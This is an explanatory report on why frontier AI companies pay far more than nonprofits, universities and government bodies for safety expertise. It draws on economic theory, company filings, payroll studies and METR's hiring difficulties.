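# Industry pay and the hiring of safety experts in AI, biosecurity and nuclear policy

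## Why do employers pay such different amounts for the same expertise?

AI safety, biosecurity and nuclear policy all depend on people with scarce technical training. AI safety is work to keep AI systems reliable and under human control, and to prevent their misuse. Biosecurity is work to prevent, detect and respond to dangerous outbreaks, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. Nuclear policy covers arms control, non-proliferation, deterrence and the safety and security of nuclear material. Public-interest employers, meaning nonprofits, universities and government bodies, do much of this work. Companies want many of the same people and often pay more (several times more in AI). The pay gap between two employers is the difference in the total compensation they offer people with comparable skills.

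### Who is hiring, and whom

Frontier AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable AI models, hire machine-learning researchers to invent and test training methods, and engineers to run the experiments. AI safety nonprofits, computer science departments and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute want the same researchers, often to examine the companies' models. Both groups also hire policy analysts to turn technical findings into rules.

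In biosecurity, the public-interest employers are health agencies, universities and nonprofits. They look for virologists, epidemiologists and other biologists who can judge which experiments are dangerous and how an outbreak would spread. Biotechnology and pharmaceutical firms recruit from the same doctoral programmes. Nuclear policy work requires analysts who know treaties and weapons programmes, as well as nuclear engineers and physicists, whom reactor builders and defence contractors also want. Fewer companies compete to hire a specialist in treaty verification than a reactor engineer, so pay gaps can differ as much within a field as between fields.

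### What counts as pay

Total compensation is salary, bonus and the yearly value of stock awards. These awards, called equity, are company shares or rights to shares. Companies usually hand them over in stages, so an employee who leaves early forfeits the rest.

A hypothetical company offer includes a salary of $300,000, an annual bonus of $50,000 and shares worth $1.2 million spread over four years, for total compensation of $650,000 a year. Nonprofits and governments have no shares to give. Compared with a nonprofit salary of $180,000, the company's salary is $120,000 higher, but its total compensation is $470,000 higher. If the shares double in value, the company job pays $950,000 a year; if they become worthless, it pays $350,000. Shares in an unlisted company are also hard to sell, and a cautious candidate may count them at less than their stated value.

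This definition of total compensation excludes health insurance, pensions and paid leave. These benefits make up about 30 per cent of the average American worker's compensation, according to *Non-Wage Amenities* (Mas, 2025), a review of research on what jobs offer besides wages. Comparing total compensation therefore overstates a company's advantage when its rival offers a much better pension.

### Where the gaps come from

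Firms that earn a lot of revenue per worker end up sharing some of it with their staff, which economists call rent-sharing. In a perfectly competitive labour market, a firm's wealth would not affect its pay, because every employer would pay the going rate for a skill and any firm that paid less would lose its staff. In real markets, looking for a job takes time, replacing a researcher is costly, and a researcher with a rival offer can bargain. Mas cites a study of people on unemployment insurance in which differences in offers to equally productive people accounted for a quarter of all the variation in wage offers.

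Employers with high revenue can afford better conditions as well as higher salaries. *Pay and Beyond* (Castaneda, Bone and Stephany, 2025) examined about ten million American job advertisements from 2018 to 2025. Advertisements that asked for AI skills, which already earned a wage premium, were more likely than comparable ones to mention remote work, parental leave and an inclusive culture. Before generative AI spread in late 2022, the largest listed firms tended to combine high pay with benefits, while smaller firms offered benefits partly in place of pay. That difference has since narrowed. Advertisements show what employers promise, which may differ from actual working conditions, but they give little support to the idea that AI employers pay well to make up for otherwise unattractive jobs.

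Public-interest employers have no comparable revenue to share. Nonprofits depend on grants, and legislators control the budgets and pay scales of government departments. If a biosecurity analyst helps prevent an epidemic, the analyst's institute receives no money from the people who stayed healthy.

Revenue per worker explains why a whole company pays well, but it does less to explain why a few people in that company earn many times what their colleagues do. In 1981 the economist Sherwin Rosen proposed an explanation now known as the superstar effect. He argued that small differences in skill lead to large differences in pay when one person's work can reach a very large market and several lesser performers cannot together replace the best one. Suppose one researcher can make a product better than a rival could, by an amount worth ten cents a year to each user. The same difference in skill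 is worth $1,000 a year if the product has ten thousand users and $100 million a year if it has a billion.

*The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, applies the idea to frontier AI companies. The best-paid researchers there may earn over a hundred times a postdoc's salary. The same few models serve almost a billion users. Computing power limits how many large experiments a company can run, so extra staff cannot make up for choosing the wrong ones. In the essay's example, a company can run ten experiments at once. A star learns something useful from three of them, and a very good researcher from two. Hiring more very good researchers does not help much, because they all learn from the same two experiments.

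Epoch AI also gives other explanations for high pay: top researchers know the results of costly experiments that competitors have not run, many of them manage teams, and companies that believe they are in a race will pay heavily for a slight edge. Nobody has a good measure of researcher quality, so nobody can say how much of a star's pay each explanation accounts for. If Rosen's effect accounts for much of it, someone almost as able would cost public-interest employers far less. The effect should also be weaker where work does not scale. An engineer who inspects one reactor at a time resembles the plumbers and truck drivers whom the essay contrasts with actors and musicians.

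A third cause is workers' own preferences. A compensating differential is the pay a person gives up, or demands, because of other features of a job. People accept less for interesting work or a secure post, and ask for more if the work is dangerous, dull or at odds with their values. The market price of such a feature depends on the marginal worker, who would choose differently if the wage changed slightly. Mas reports that before the pandemic, the average worker valued the option of working from home at 8 per cent of wages. Only about a tenth of jobs offered it, however, and the marginal worker valued it at 21 per cent. The average worker's preferences can therefore be a poor guide to those of the people an employer is trying to hire.

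Compensating differentials, or higher pay for worse conditions, cannot account for most of the variation in pay between firms. If they could, high-paying firms would be clearly worse places to work, and the evidence for that is mixed. Anders Humlum, Mette Rasmussen and Evan Rose asked over 20,000 Danes who had recently changed jobs for the lowest pay at which they would return to their old one. *Firm Premia and Match Effects in Pay vs. Amenities* (2025), a research brief from BFI at the University of Chicago, reports that a move to 10 per cent higher pay came with a fall of about 5 per cent in the value of everything else about the job. Most of that fall came from the fit between the individual worker and the firm. Education and public administration ranked near the top for non-pay value, but the differences between sectors came to only a few per cent of pay. In *Firm Pay, Amenities, and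 Inequality*, Caldwell, Haegele and Heining (2026) had workers rank hypothetical offers from real firms at randomised wages, and found that high-wage firms offered conditions no worse than others. Lavetti (2023), in *Compensating Wage Differentials in Labor Markets*, recounts a long history of credibility problems with estimates in this area. One is that able workers tend to get both better pay and better conditions. Studies that follow the same workers over time reduced that bias but showed that other biases also mattered.

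A nonprofit or ministry probably won't win candidates from a rich company by offering more comfort. Its advantage, if it has one, is that it can offer things the company can't easily offer, such as independence or a public mission, to candidates who care a great deal about them.

### When does someone take the lower offer?

The choice can be written as a condition. Let P be the pay in the public-interest job, C the pay at the company, and v the money value that one particular person puts on the mission, freedom and security of the public-interest job compared with the company's. The person takes the public-interest job if

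P + v ≥ C

or, put another way, if v is at least as large as the pay gap, C − P. The value v can be negative. Someone who wants the company's computing power and colleagues, or who expects to do more good inside it, would need extra pay to stay out.

In an invented example, ten equally skilled candidates each have an offer of $150,000 from a nonprofit and a larger one from a company. Their values of v, in thousands of dollars a year, are −20, 0, 15, 30, 50, 80, 120, 180, 300 and 600.

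| Company's offer | Pay gap | Candidates who choose the nonprofit |
|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | $0 | 9 |
| $170,000 | $20,000 | 7 |
| $200,000 | $50,000 | 6 |
| $250,000 | $100,000 | 4 |
| $400,000 | $250,000 | 2 |
| $1,000,000 | $850,000 | 0 |

As the pay gap grows from zero to $100,000, the nonprofit loses five of its nine willing candidates, because most candidates in this invented example place only a modest value on the work. The two who remain at a gap of $250,000 care a great deal about the work, and a small change in pay would not change either one's decision.

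Suppose the company offers $250,000 and the nonprofit raises its pay from $150,000 to $170,000. The gap shrinks to $80,000 and a fifth candidate accepts. If the nonprofit pays everyone the same, its wage bill rises from $600,000 for four people to $850,000 for five. The extra person therefore costs $250,000, of which $80,000 goes to people who would have come anyway. If the company offers $1 million instead, the same raise attracts nobody, and the nonprofit would have to pay $400,000 to hire even its most devoted candidate.

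Labour supply elasticity is the percentage rise in the number of people willing to work for an employer when its pay rises by one per cent. In the example, a 13 per cent raise increases that number by 25 per cent, so the elasticity is about 1.9.

The example understates the nonprofit's difficulty in hiring because it gives all ten candidates the same company offer. The superstar effect implies that the most able candidates get the largest offers. They therefore face the widest gap between company and public-interest pay, and a public-interest employer could lose them first even if they cared about its mission as much as the others did.

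### What scientists gave up in Scott Stern's study

Researchers can rarely observe v, because records include the job a person took but not the offers they declined. Comparing different people's salaries can mislead, because a brilliant scientist may get both more freedom and more money than a mediocre one. The economist Scott Stern avoided these problems in "Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?" (2004) by comparing offers made to the same person at the same time.

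Williams (2015), in *Scientific workforce*, a set of MIT lecture notes, describes the design of Stern's study. Stern surveyed biologists who were finishing a first postdoctoral post at a leading university or medical centre and looking for a long-term job. The main data are 164 offers to 66 people who each had more than one. For each offer, Stern recorded the salary and how far the employer behaved like a scientific institution: whether it let researchers publish, how strongly it rewarded publication, and whether they could continue their own projects. Stern then tested whether, among the offers to one person, those from more scientific employers paid less.

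The central estimate was a coefficient of −0.19 on the logarithm of salary, which Williams reads as a discount of about 20 per cent (an exact conversion gives 17). When Stern did not adjust for who received each offer, the estimate turned slightly positive. The discount held among non-academic offers alone, so it does not merely reflect the difference between universities and firms.

Scientists may value the freedom to publish more than the pay discount suggests. In Stern's model, firms can profit from open science, perhaps because it makes their researchers more productive, and share some of that profit through higher wages. If a biologist values the freedom to publish at $30,000 a year and the firm shares $10,000 of its gain, the salary falls by only $20,000.

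Philippe Aghion, Mathias Dewatripont and Jeremy Stein built on Stern's result with a theory of why universities can hire scientists for less. In their model, as Williams sets it out, a company can assign its scientists to the most profitable project, so they demand extra pay equal to the dollar value of their dislike of unwelcome work multiplied by the chance of being given it. If they dislike that work as much as losing $50,000 and the chance is 60 per cent, the company must pay them an extra $30,000. A university avoids this premium by letting scientists choose their projects, but gives up the power to direct them.

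Stern's study covers only a few dozen biologists, and it estimates the pay they give up for the freedom to do science, not for a mission to prevent pandemics or nuclear war. Williams points out that a young scientist might also accept lower pay to build up publications and earn more later, in which case the discount is partly an investment. A discount of about a fifth also doesn't show how many people would turn down several times their salary. It would explain a choice of $160,000 over $200,000, but the largest offers in AI are far outside that range.

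The average also hides wide differences among scientists. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, used data on more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates about to enter the job market. Some would not give up publishing at almost any price, but over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would give it up without extra pay. Based on an earlier survey of 1,400 junior life scientists, Sauermann and Roach suggested in *The Price of Silence* that firms could keep results secret without paying a large premium if they recruited people who cared little about publishing. Some of this sorting begins before any job offer. Roach and Sauermann (2010), in *A taste for science*, found that PhD students who preferred industry had a weaker taste for science and cared more about salary than those who preferred academia.

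In the 2014 study, people who rated their own ability highly and had trained at top institutions placed a higher monetary value on being able to publish, which should favour employers that allow it. But they still cost more to hire than their peers, even when the job let them publish.

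## How much more do frontier AI companies pay?

Much of the best evidence on pay at frontier AI companies comes from accounts they must publish by law. Anthropic had to disclose its staff costs before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. OpenAI is not publicly listed, but its British subsidiary files annual accounts. In both sets of accounts, average spending per employee is more than $1 million a year, and stock awards make up about two thirds of that.

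### Anthropic's cost per employee

A company that wants to list its shares in the United States must first file a registration statement, called an S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Anthropic submitted the first version, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. The press took Anthropic's third-quarter pay figures from the revised version of 2 November, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

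From that revision, Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, put the average cost of an employee at $106,920 a month. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, so the calculation runs:

- $1.7 billion ÷ 5,300 employees = about $320,750 each for the quarter
- $320,750 ÷ 3 months = about $106,900 a month
- $320,750 × 4 quarters = about $1.28 million a year

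The $1.7 billion includes salaries, bonuses, benefits, stock and Anthropic's employer payroll taxes. *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report relaying Business Insider's account of the filing, says stock is the largest item, at $1.1 billion. That comes to about $830,000 per employee a year in stock and $453,000 in everything else.

Dividing by the headcount at the end of the quarter makes the average cost per employee too low, because many of those 5,300 people had joined recently. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) gives a headcount of roughly 940 at the end of 2024. If Anthropic grew at a steady percentage rate after that, it had about 4,700 employees on average during the third quarter, and each cost an average of about $1.45 million a year.

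Multiplying one quarter's costs by four is also risky because stock costs can jump from one quarter to the next. Stock accounted for $1.9 billion of the $2.6 billion rise in personnel costs between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Personnel costs in the first half of 2026 were $3.152 billion, or nearly $1.6 billion a quarter. Anthropic had fewer employees then than in the summer, so the cost per head was probably higher in the spring.

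Anthropic can afford this because its revenue has grown even faster than its payroll. EconoTimes reports revenue of more than $6.6 million per employee over the year to September 2026, up from $1.4 million a year earlier. In the first half of 2026 the company spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure, nearly three times what it spent on people. Raising everyone's pay by a tenth would have cost about $315 million over those six months, or 2 per cent of revenue. However, Kabir reports that the company made a net loss of $104 billion in the first nine months of the year.

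### Why the average is not an offer

This $1.28 million average is a poor guide to what Anthropic would offer a safety researcher. It includes payroll taxes and benefits as well as pay. It also covers executives, salespeople, lawyers and researchers, and a few very large awards can pull it far above what most of them earn. For example, if nine people cost $700,000 each and a tenth costs $6.5 million, the average is $1.28 million, although nobody costs close to that amount.

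Stock awards distort the figure further. Under American accounting rules, a company normally values an award on the grant date and spreads that value over the years in which the employee earns the shares. Suppose an engineer joined a company two years ago and received shares then worth $800,000, to be earned over four years. The company records a cost of $200,000 a year. If the share price has since tripled, each year's shares are now worth $600,000. Someone who joins today with an $800,000 award gets a third as many shares and doesn't benefit from the earlier rise.

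Anthropic's average cost per employee can therefore be lower than what early employees receive and higher than what the company offers new hires. It measures Anthropic's spending on staff well, but it is only a rough guide to the offers nonprofits have to compete with.

### What OpenAI pays

OpenAI's stock compensation averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across roughly 4,000 employees, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by Fortune (2026). The technology news site CTech reports that employees also receive high base salaries and substantial bonuses, and that some research and engineering staff received one-off bonuses of several million dollars.

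The accounts of OpenAI's British subsidiary give a fuller breakdown. *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) reports total staff costs of £258 million for an average of 110 employees. Wages and salaries came to £87.3 million, or about £794,000 each, and share awards to £168 million, or about £1.5 million each. Pensions and other benefits made up the small remainder. At $1.30 to the pound, the average employee cost about $3 million, roughly twice the average stock award across OpenAI.

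The subsidiary had only 110 employees, so a few senior researchers could account for much of this pay. If ten of them had received £5 million each in salary and bonus, the other hundred would have averaged £373,000. Some employees also work outside research, because the subsidiary builds up OpenAI's commercial business in Britain. It reported research and development costs of £117.8 million, less than half its staff costs. Unless that figure leaves out share awards, OpenAI was paying a lot to people outside research.

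### Researchers and postdocs

Company averages mix occupations, so estimates for individual grades are a useful check. Epoch AI estimates that most researchers at frontier companies earn around $1 million a year, based on OpenAI's L4 and L5 grades on Levels.fyi, a website that collects pay reports from employees. Reporting is voluntary and those grades are probably above entry level, but the estimate is of the same order of magnitude as the pay figures in the company accounts.

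Epoch AI estimates from US National Science Foundation data that postdocs, who hold temporary research posts after a PhD, earn about $50,000. It calls all these numbers ballpark figures.

| Who | Average or estimate | Period | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, all employees | $1.28 million a year | Third quarter of 2026, multiplied by four | Salary, bonus, benefits, payroll taxes and stock | Calculated from Kabir |
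| OpenAI, all employees | $1.5 million | 2025 | Stock only | Fortune |
| OpenAI's UK subsidiary, all employees | £2.3 million | 2025 | Salary, pension, stock and other benefits | Ingham |
| Researchers at frontier AI companies | About $1 million a year | Estimate published in 2026 | Total compensation | Epoch AI |
| Best-paid researchers | Over $30 million a year | Estimate published in 2026 | Total compensation, from news reports | Epoch AI |
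| Postdocs | About $50,000 a year | Estimate published in 2026 | Annual pay | Epoch AI |

Postdocs don't represent everyone who works on the public-interest side. METR, a nonprofit that tests what frontier models can do, and the UK AI Security Institute also need experienced engineers and researchers, who earn more than postdocs. A ratio based on postdoc pay is therefore close to the upper limit of the pay gap for ordinary researchers.

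### The nine-figure offers

In 2025 Meta allegedly offered OpenAI researchers packages of $100 million. Kabir mentions a Meta recruit whose package was reportedly worth more than $1 billion and who left in September 2026, after one year. Such totals usually cover several years. If a company spread $1 billion of shares evenly over four years, someone who left after the first year would receive only a quarter of them.

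Offers this large are a poor guide to the market for most safety researchers, and there are too few of them to explain the averages. One employee paid $100 million a year would add about $19,000 to the average at a company of 5,300 people. Ten would add $189,000, which is 15 per cent of Anthropic's average of $1.28 million. Most of that average must come from high pay spread much more widely through the company.

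### Do safety staff earn less than their colleagues?

Neither Anthropic's reported costs nor OpenAI's British accounts separate the pay of people who work on safety from that of people who work on making models more capable. A large pay gap between the two groups would be hard to sustain at the ordinary grades, because they share many skills and an engineer who earned much less on a safety team could ask to move to another team or take a rival's offer.

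Capabilities researchers are more likely to earn more than safety researchers at the very top, where the superstar effect is strongest, because a discovery that improves a model's abilities may bring in more revenue than one that makes its failures easier to detect. A company might still pay a leading safety researcher just as much if it feared losing customers or its reputation without that person.

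### What are the shares worth?

Until 19 November 2026, Anthropic's employees had no public market price for their shares. The company priced its public offering at $83 a share. The shares opened that day at $111.50 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*) and closed at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). On 4 December they rose almost 11 per cent to close at $91.88 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading*), so they must have closed the day before at about $82.79, slightly below the offering price.

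An employee might receive 10,000 shares a year, which at $83 each is almost exactly Anthropic's average stock cost per employee. Those shares would have been worth $1,115,000 when trading opened, about $970,000 that evening and about $828,000 two weeks later. The highest and lowest values differ by $287,000, nearly six times Epoch AI's estimate of a postdoc's pay.

Even the market price can overstate what shares are worth to a particular candidate. Newly listed companies commonly bar employees from selling for some months, and if the company does badly, the employee's job and savings both suffer. If a cautious candidate values $800,000 of shares the same as $500,000 in cash, the pay gap for that person is $300,000 smaller than it looks on paper.

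Optimists, by contrast, count the shares at more than their stated value. Before a company lists, a job there may be their only practical way to own a stake. Once it has listed, anyone with savings can buy the shares, including nonprofit employees, so a belief that Anthropic will keep growing is now a weaker reason to work there.

OpenAI employees' stock has no public price. Fortune reported a valuation of $830 billion in February 2026, and Ingham writes that by October the company was reportedly trying to raise money at about $1.4 trillion. If the share price had risen in proportion, stock worth $1.5 million in February would be worth $2.5 million in October. New shares issued in the meantime would reduce that gain. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that the company would not go public in 2026.

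### The pay ratio, and what happens if shares halve

Frontier AI companies pay staff in both cash and equity, so the ratio of their pay to public-interest pay falls when their share prices fall. Stock makes up about 65 per cent of staff costs in both Anthropic's third quarter and OpenAI's British accounts. If share prices halved, the ratio would therefore fall by about a third, whatever the public-interest employer pays.

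The table below applies this to a junior and a senior researcher. The junior researcher's company package is Epoch AI's figure of $1 million, with an assumed 65 per cent in equity. The senior researcher receives OpenAI's average stock award of $1.5 million and an assumed $500,000 in cash. The public-interest salaries, except the postdoc's, are assumptions chosen to show how much the ratio depends on them.

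| Researcher | Public-interest pay | Company pay | Ratio | Ratio if equity halves | Ratio if equity becomes worthless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior, compared with a postdoc | $50,000 | $1 million | 20 | 13.5 | 7 |
| Junior, compared with a nonprofit job | $150,000 | $1 million | 6.7 | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| Senior, at a lower nonprofit salary | $250,000 | $2 million | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Senior, at a higher nonprofit salary | $400,000 | $2 million | 5 | 3.1 | 1.3 |

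For a junior researcher, the choice of public-interest employer changes the pay ratio more than a stock market crash would. The company pays 20 times as much as a postdoc, but 6.7 times as much as a $150,000 nonprofit job. For a senior researcher with a $400,000 nonprofit offer, nearly all of the gap is equity. If the shares became worthless, the company would pay only $100,000 more than the nonprofit.

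Pay ratios can mislead about who is hardest to recruit. In the table, the senior researcher's ratio is 8 and the postdoc's is 20, but the senior researcher gives up $1.75 million a year by choosing the $250,000 job, while the postdoc gives up $950,000. Even if the shares lost half their value, the senior researcher would give up $1 million and the postdoc $625,000. A discount of a fifth, like the one Stern found among biologists, would only reduce a $1 million offer to $800,000.

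## What do company offers do to AI safety nonprofits and universities?

The effect of company offers is easiest to measure at universities, because American payroll records can be used to track researchers after they leave. AI safety nonprofits are small and mostly new, so the evidence on them comes from job advertisements, interviews and voluntary surveys.

### Who leaves universities

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) links researchers' scientific papers to confidential US Census Bureau records of their employers and quarterly earnings. The data cover 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021. Payroll records make it possible to track researchers who leave universities even if they stop publishing, as they often do. Studies that rely on publications alone lose track of many of them.

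The 42,000 people publish mainly in AI or a neighbouring field such as data science. Only a small share are AI safety specialists, and the study doesn't identify them separately. It also counts every employer outside higher education as industry, so a computer scientist who left Berkeley for the nonprofit METR would be counted as moving to industry. However, AI safety nonprofits employed too few people before 2021 to affect the totals.

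By 2019, 68 per cent of the researchers worked in industry, up from 48 per cent in 2001. The share who left universities each year rose from 2.2 to 3.4 per cent through the 2010s and into the early 2020s. If everyone had the same chance of leaving and nobody came back, a group of 100 would lose 20 people in ten years at the lower rate and 29 at the higher one. Some do come back, but about 70 per cent of those who left stayed in industry over the next five years.

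Young researchers left most often. Among those under 40, the share leaving each year rose from about 4.4 per cent in 2010 to 6.6 per cent in 2021, though part of that rise was a recovery from the hiring slump after the 2008 financial crisis. The median age of AI researchers in industry fell from 39 to 37, while at universities it stayed at 42.

These leavers include new doctoral graduates as well as faculty. People enter the data when they publish their first paper, so a doctoral student on the university payroll who publishes, graduates and joins Google counts as a departure. The exit rate could therefore have risen as AI doctoral programmes grew, without any more professors leaving.

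The rate at which under-40s moved to large, established firms rose from 2.6 to 3.8 per cent a year after 2017, when Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The rate for all other firms stayed flat. Large, established firms are those at least 20 years old with at least 1,000 employees. Google was founded in 1998 and would have reached that age in about 2018, so some of the rise may come from moves to Google being counted in this group for the first time. OpenAI and Anthropic are too young to qualify. The data stop a year before ChatGPT's release, so they cover an earlier, calmer market than the one in which Anthropic's staff cost an average of $1.28 million a year.

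BFI, which published the study, says AI research has shifted from universities to a system that large incumbent firms increasingly dominate. That is a fair description of where people work, but it fits the publication record less well, because industry's share of AI papers rose only from 27 to 32 per cent over the period.

### The gap for stars and the gap for everyone else

The study's most quoted figure is for the highest earners. In 2001, a researcher at the 99th percentile earned $595,000 in industry and $301,000 at a university, in 2015 dollars. By 2021 the figures were $1.94 million and $392,000. The gap had grown fivefold, from $294,000 to about $1.5 million, while among scientists of all fields it grew by only 75 per cent. The industry figure includes shares received and options exercised, but leaves out unexercised options and later gains in share prices, so it is probably too low.

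Most researchers faced a far smaller gap. Between 2011 and 2021, men averaged $158,000 in industry and $93,000 at universities, and women $113,000 and $77,000. Akcigit and colleagues average the logarithms of earnings, which limits the effect of a few very large salaries. A typical man would have given up about $65,000 a year by staying at a university, and a typical woman about $36,000. Those are large sums for a household, but people sometimes give up that much for work they prefer.

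Average pay for AI academics fell by 22 per cent in real terms between 2001 and 2021, compared with less than 1 per cent for academic scientists as a whole. This probably doesn't mean that universities cut AI professors' pay. Akcigit and colleagues attribute the difference to the field's rapid growth, which brought in more doctoral students and adjunct teachers on low pay.

### Papers and patents after the move

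Akcigit and colleagues studied what happens to researchers' work when they leave a university for industry by comparing them with people who moved from one university to another. The two groups worked in the same field, were the same age and moved in the same year. Both had shown they were willing to change jobs, so the comparison is fairer than one between people who left and people who stayed. The study followed each person from three years before the move to three years after.

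By the third year, the AI researchers who had gone to industry were earning 63 per cent more than those who had changed universities, after allowing for earlier differences. Among scientists of all fields, the premium was 23 per cent. For the AI researchers who went to industry, the chance of publishing anything in a given year fell by 30 percentage points, or about a third, and the number of papers fell by about 65 per cent.

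Patents rose more than sixfold, but from a low base. Few of these researchers had patented anything before, and their chance of being granted a patent in a given year rose by only 6 percentage points. The fall in papers involves many more people. It was measured for moves made between 2004 and 2018, when several large technology companies ran research groups that published freely, so the loss of public research per departure may be larger now.

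### Does pay cause the moves?

Pay and departures rose together, and the people who left got large raises, but neither fact shows how many would have stayed if companies had paid less. After AlexNet, a neural network, won an important image-recognition contest in 2012, technology companies bid up salaries and built the computing clusters the new methods required. A professor who left for Google in 2015 got more money, more processors and more data at once, so payroll records can't show which of these motivated the move.

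The comparison between movers doesn't solve this, because it leaves out everyone who turned an offer down. Suppose ten professors each get a company offer worth 63 per cent more than their salary. Whether one leaves or all ten do, every mover in the records has a raise of 63 per cent. To isolate the effect of pay, researchers would need an event that raised company salaries for some people without changing the computing power or the projects on offer. Akcigit and colleagues present their results as a description of how much talent moved and where, and don't claim to have found such an event.

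Second jobs are a further hint that company money itself has some effect on researchers' choices. The share of university AI researchers who held more than one job rose from 9.9 per cent in 2001–2016 to 11.5 per cent in 2017–2021, while the share among scientists generally didn't change. The true numbers are higher because the payroll data leave out consulting fees. These researchers kept their university posts, so they hadn't simply tired of academic life, but they may have wanted the company's computers as well as its money.

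Pay probably explains some of the departures, then, but the study gives no basis for putting a number on that share.

### Should universities bid for stars?

Sanders and Schneier (2026) argue in *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future*, a comment in Nature, that universities should not join the bidding for AI researchers. They cite Roman Jurowetzki and colleagues, who used a model based on nearly seven million papers to estimate how likely researchers were to move to industry in the following year. Those about five years into their careers whose work was among the most cited were 100 times more likely to move than those ten years in with average citations.

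That ratio compares people who differ in both seniority and citations, so it doesn't isolate the effect of being a star. It also doesn't measure how many people leave. If the average veteran has a 1 in 2,000 chance of moving in a given year, the young star has a 1 in 20 chance, and 19 out of 20 such stars stay for another year. The ratio is consistent with the payroll data on age, and it also shows that companies hire young people whose work others already use. A department would expect these people to run its research groups ten years later.

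Sanders and Schneier mainly argue that science depends on teams. They cite a study of publications from 1900 to 2011 in which papers by larger collaborations had more impact, and they point to LIGO, the collaboration that first detected gravitational waves. The argument is weaker than it looks, because a large team may succeed when one member makes the decisive choices, and the frontier companies that pay for stars also employ large teams. Epoch AI's explanation of star pay is that scarce computing power makes good judgement valuable, which is consistent with every fact in the comment about team size.

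Sanders and Schneier's practical advice is better than that argument. They want universities to raise stipends for graduate students and salaries for postdocs, and to limit pay growth for prominent professors. Young researchers leave most often, and the typical pay gap is tens of thousands of dollars, which a university could at least narrow, whereas it could not close a gap of $1.5 million. The drawback is that some prominent professors will leave sooner and no longer train students there. Sanders and Schneier expect strong institutions to survive such losses, which is plausible for a big department but less so for a small one that depends on two or three people.

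They also want universities to compete on freedom and public purpose. They cite evidence that industrial research jobs that allow publication pay roughly 20 per cent less than comparable jobs that forbid it, about the same discount that Stern found among biologists. A 20 per cent cut would reduce the average man's industry pay from $158,000 to $126,000, still $33,000 more than the university average. At that rate, freedom to publish could make up for about half of the average pay gap, but almost none of the gap for star researchers.

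Sanders and Schneier cite the language model Apertus as an example of public purpose. Swiss public institutions built it and released its training data and development process as well as the model itself. Few companies would let a researcher work that openly. Sanders and Schneier give no figures on whether the project helped the Swiss universities recruit or keep anyone.

### METR has money and can't find people

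METR is a useful test because its pay is much closer to company pay than university pay is. Beth Barnes founded it after leaving OpenAI in 2022. By August 2026 it had 35 staff and worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta to assess their newest models. According to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese news report relaying a Business Insider interview, Barnes said METR could raise the money it needed and wanted to be many times larger, but was held back by a shortage of people. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, said the shortage already limited how many questions the team could study.

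METR's job advertisements are harder evidence than an employer's statements about its own hiring, at least of what METR is willing to pay. METR's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), a vacancy posted in March, gives a range of $285,548 to $503,116. Another advertisement, METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, gives a base salary of $250,000 to $450,000 and adds that very experienced and exceptional researchers could get much more. In 2024 METR was offering research scientists $158,000 to $365,000 and, in a separate vacancy, engineers $180,000 to $420,000. Even compared with the engineers' range, the March 2026 range is 59 per cent higher at the bottom and 20 per cent higher at the top, yet METR is still short of people.

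METR's *Careers* page promises base salaries competitive with those of top AI companies, and for cash that seems to be true. Anthropic spent an average of about $453,000 a year per employee on everything except stock, and METR's top advertised salary is higher than that. But Anthropic also spent about $830,000 per employee on stock. Chris Painter, METR's president, said in the Business Insider interview that METR's pay is similar to the companies', but without the equity. A candidate with equal cash offers from both would give up about $830,000 a year by choosing METR.

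So when Barnes says that money isn't the constraint, she means that METR can fund more posts at its current rates. She isn't saying whether it could fill them by paying $1.3 million each.

METR's independence makes the equity problem worse. It refuses donations from frontier AI companies and their employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. A researcher who leaves Anthropic for METR loses the shares they haven't yet earned, and may also have to sell the shares they have earned before working on an assessment of Anthropic. A researcher who expects the share price to rise would see that sale as a further loss of pay.

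In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed an open letter warning that AI might be advancing faster than people could control it, according to 金融界. If one signatory in fifty had then joined METR, its staff would have grown by about three quarters. Many signatories presumably lack the skills METR needs, but resigning can also mean giving up several hundred thousand dollars a year, a much larger sacrifice than signing a letter.

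Most other public-interest employers pay much less than METR. The bottom of its March 2026 pay range is more than three times the $87,000 that AI academics averaged in 2021, though that average includes students. Nonprofits, as well as companies, can therefore outbid universities for young researchers. Kidd (2025), in *Ryan Kidd's Quick takes*, gathered pay data on many AI safety organisations from their US tax filings for 2019 to 2023, for a pay review at MATS, a research fellowship. Nonprofits must name their officers and their best-paid employees above $100,000 in these filings, so the data leave out many junior staff. The data also predate the biggest company offers.

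### The shortage is of senior people

MATS places about 120 junior researchers at a time with experienced mentors, but few employers can take them on afterwards. In late 2025 it interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at companies, nonprofits and government bodies. Technical organisations said they lacked senior people who could supervise others. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of the work drops, so some organisations couldn't grow even when they had funding. They hired only people who needed little supervision, and relied heavily on recommendations from trusted colleagues.

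MATS calls this a summary of impressions, not a quantitative study, and it chose the interviewees itself. Still, the finding is more believable because MATS is a training programme that depends on donations and has little to gain from reporting that employers can't absorb its graduates.

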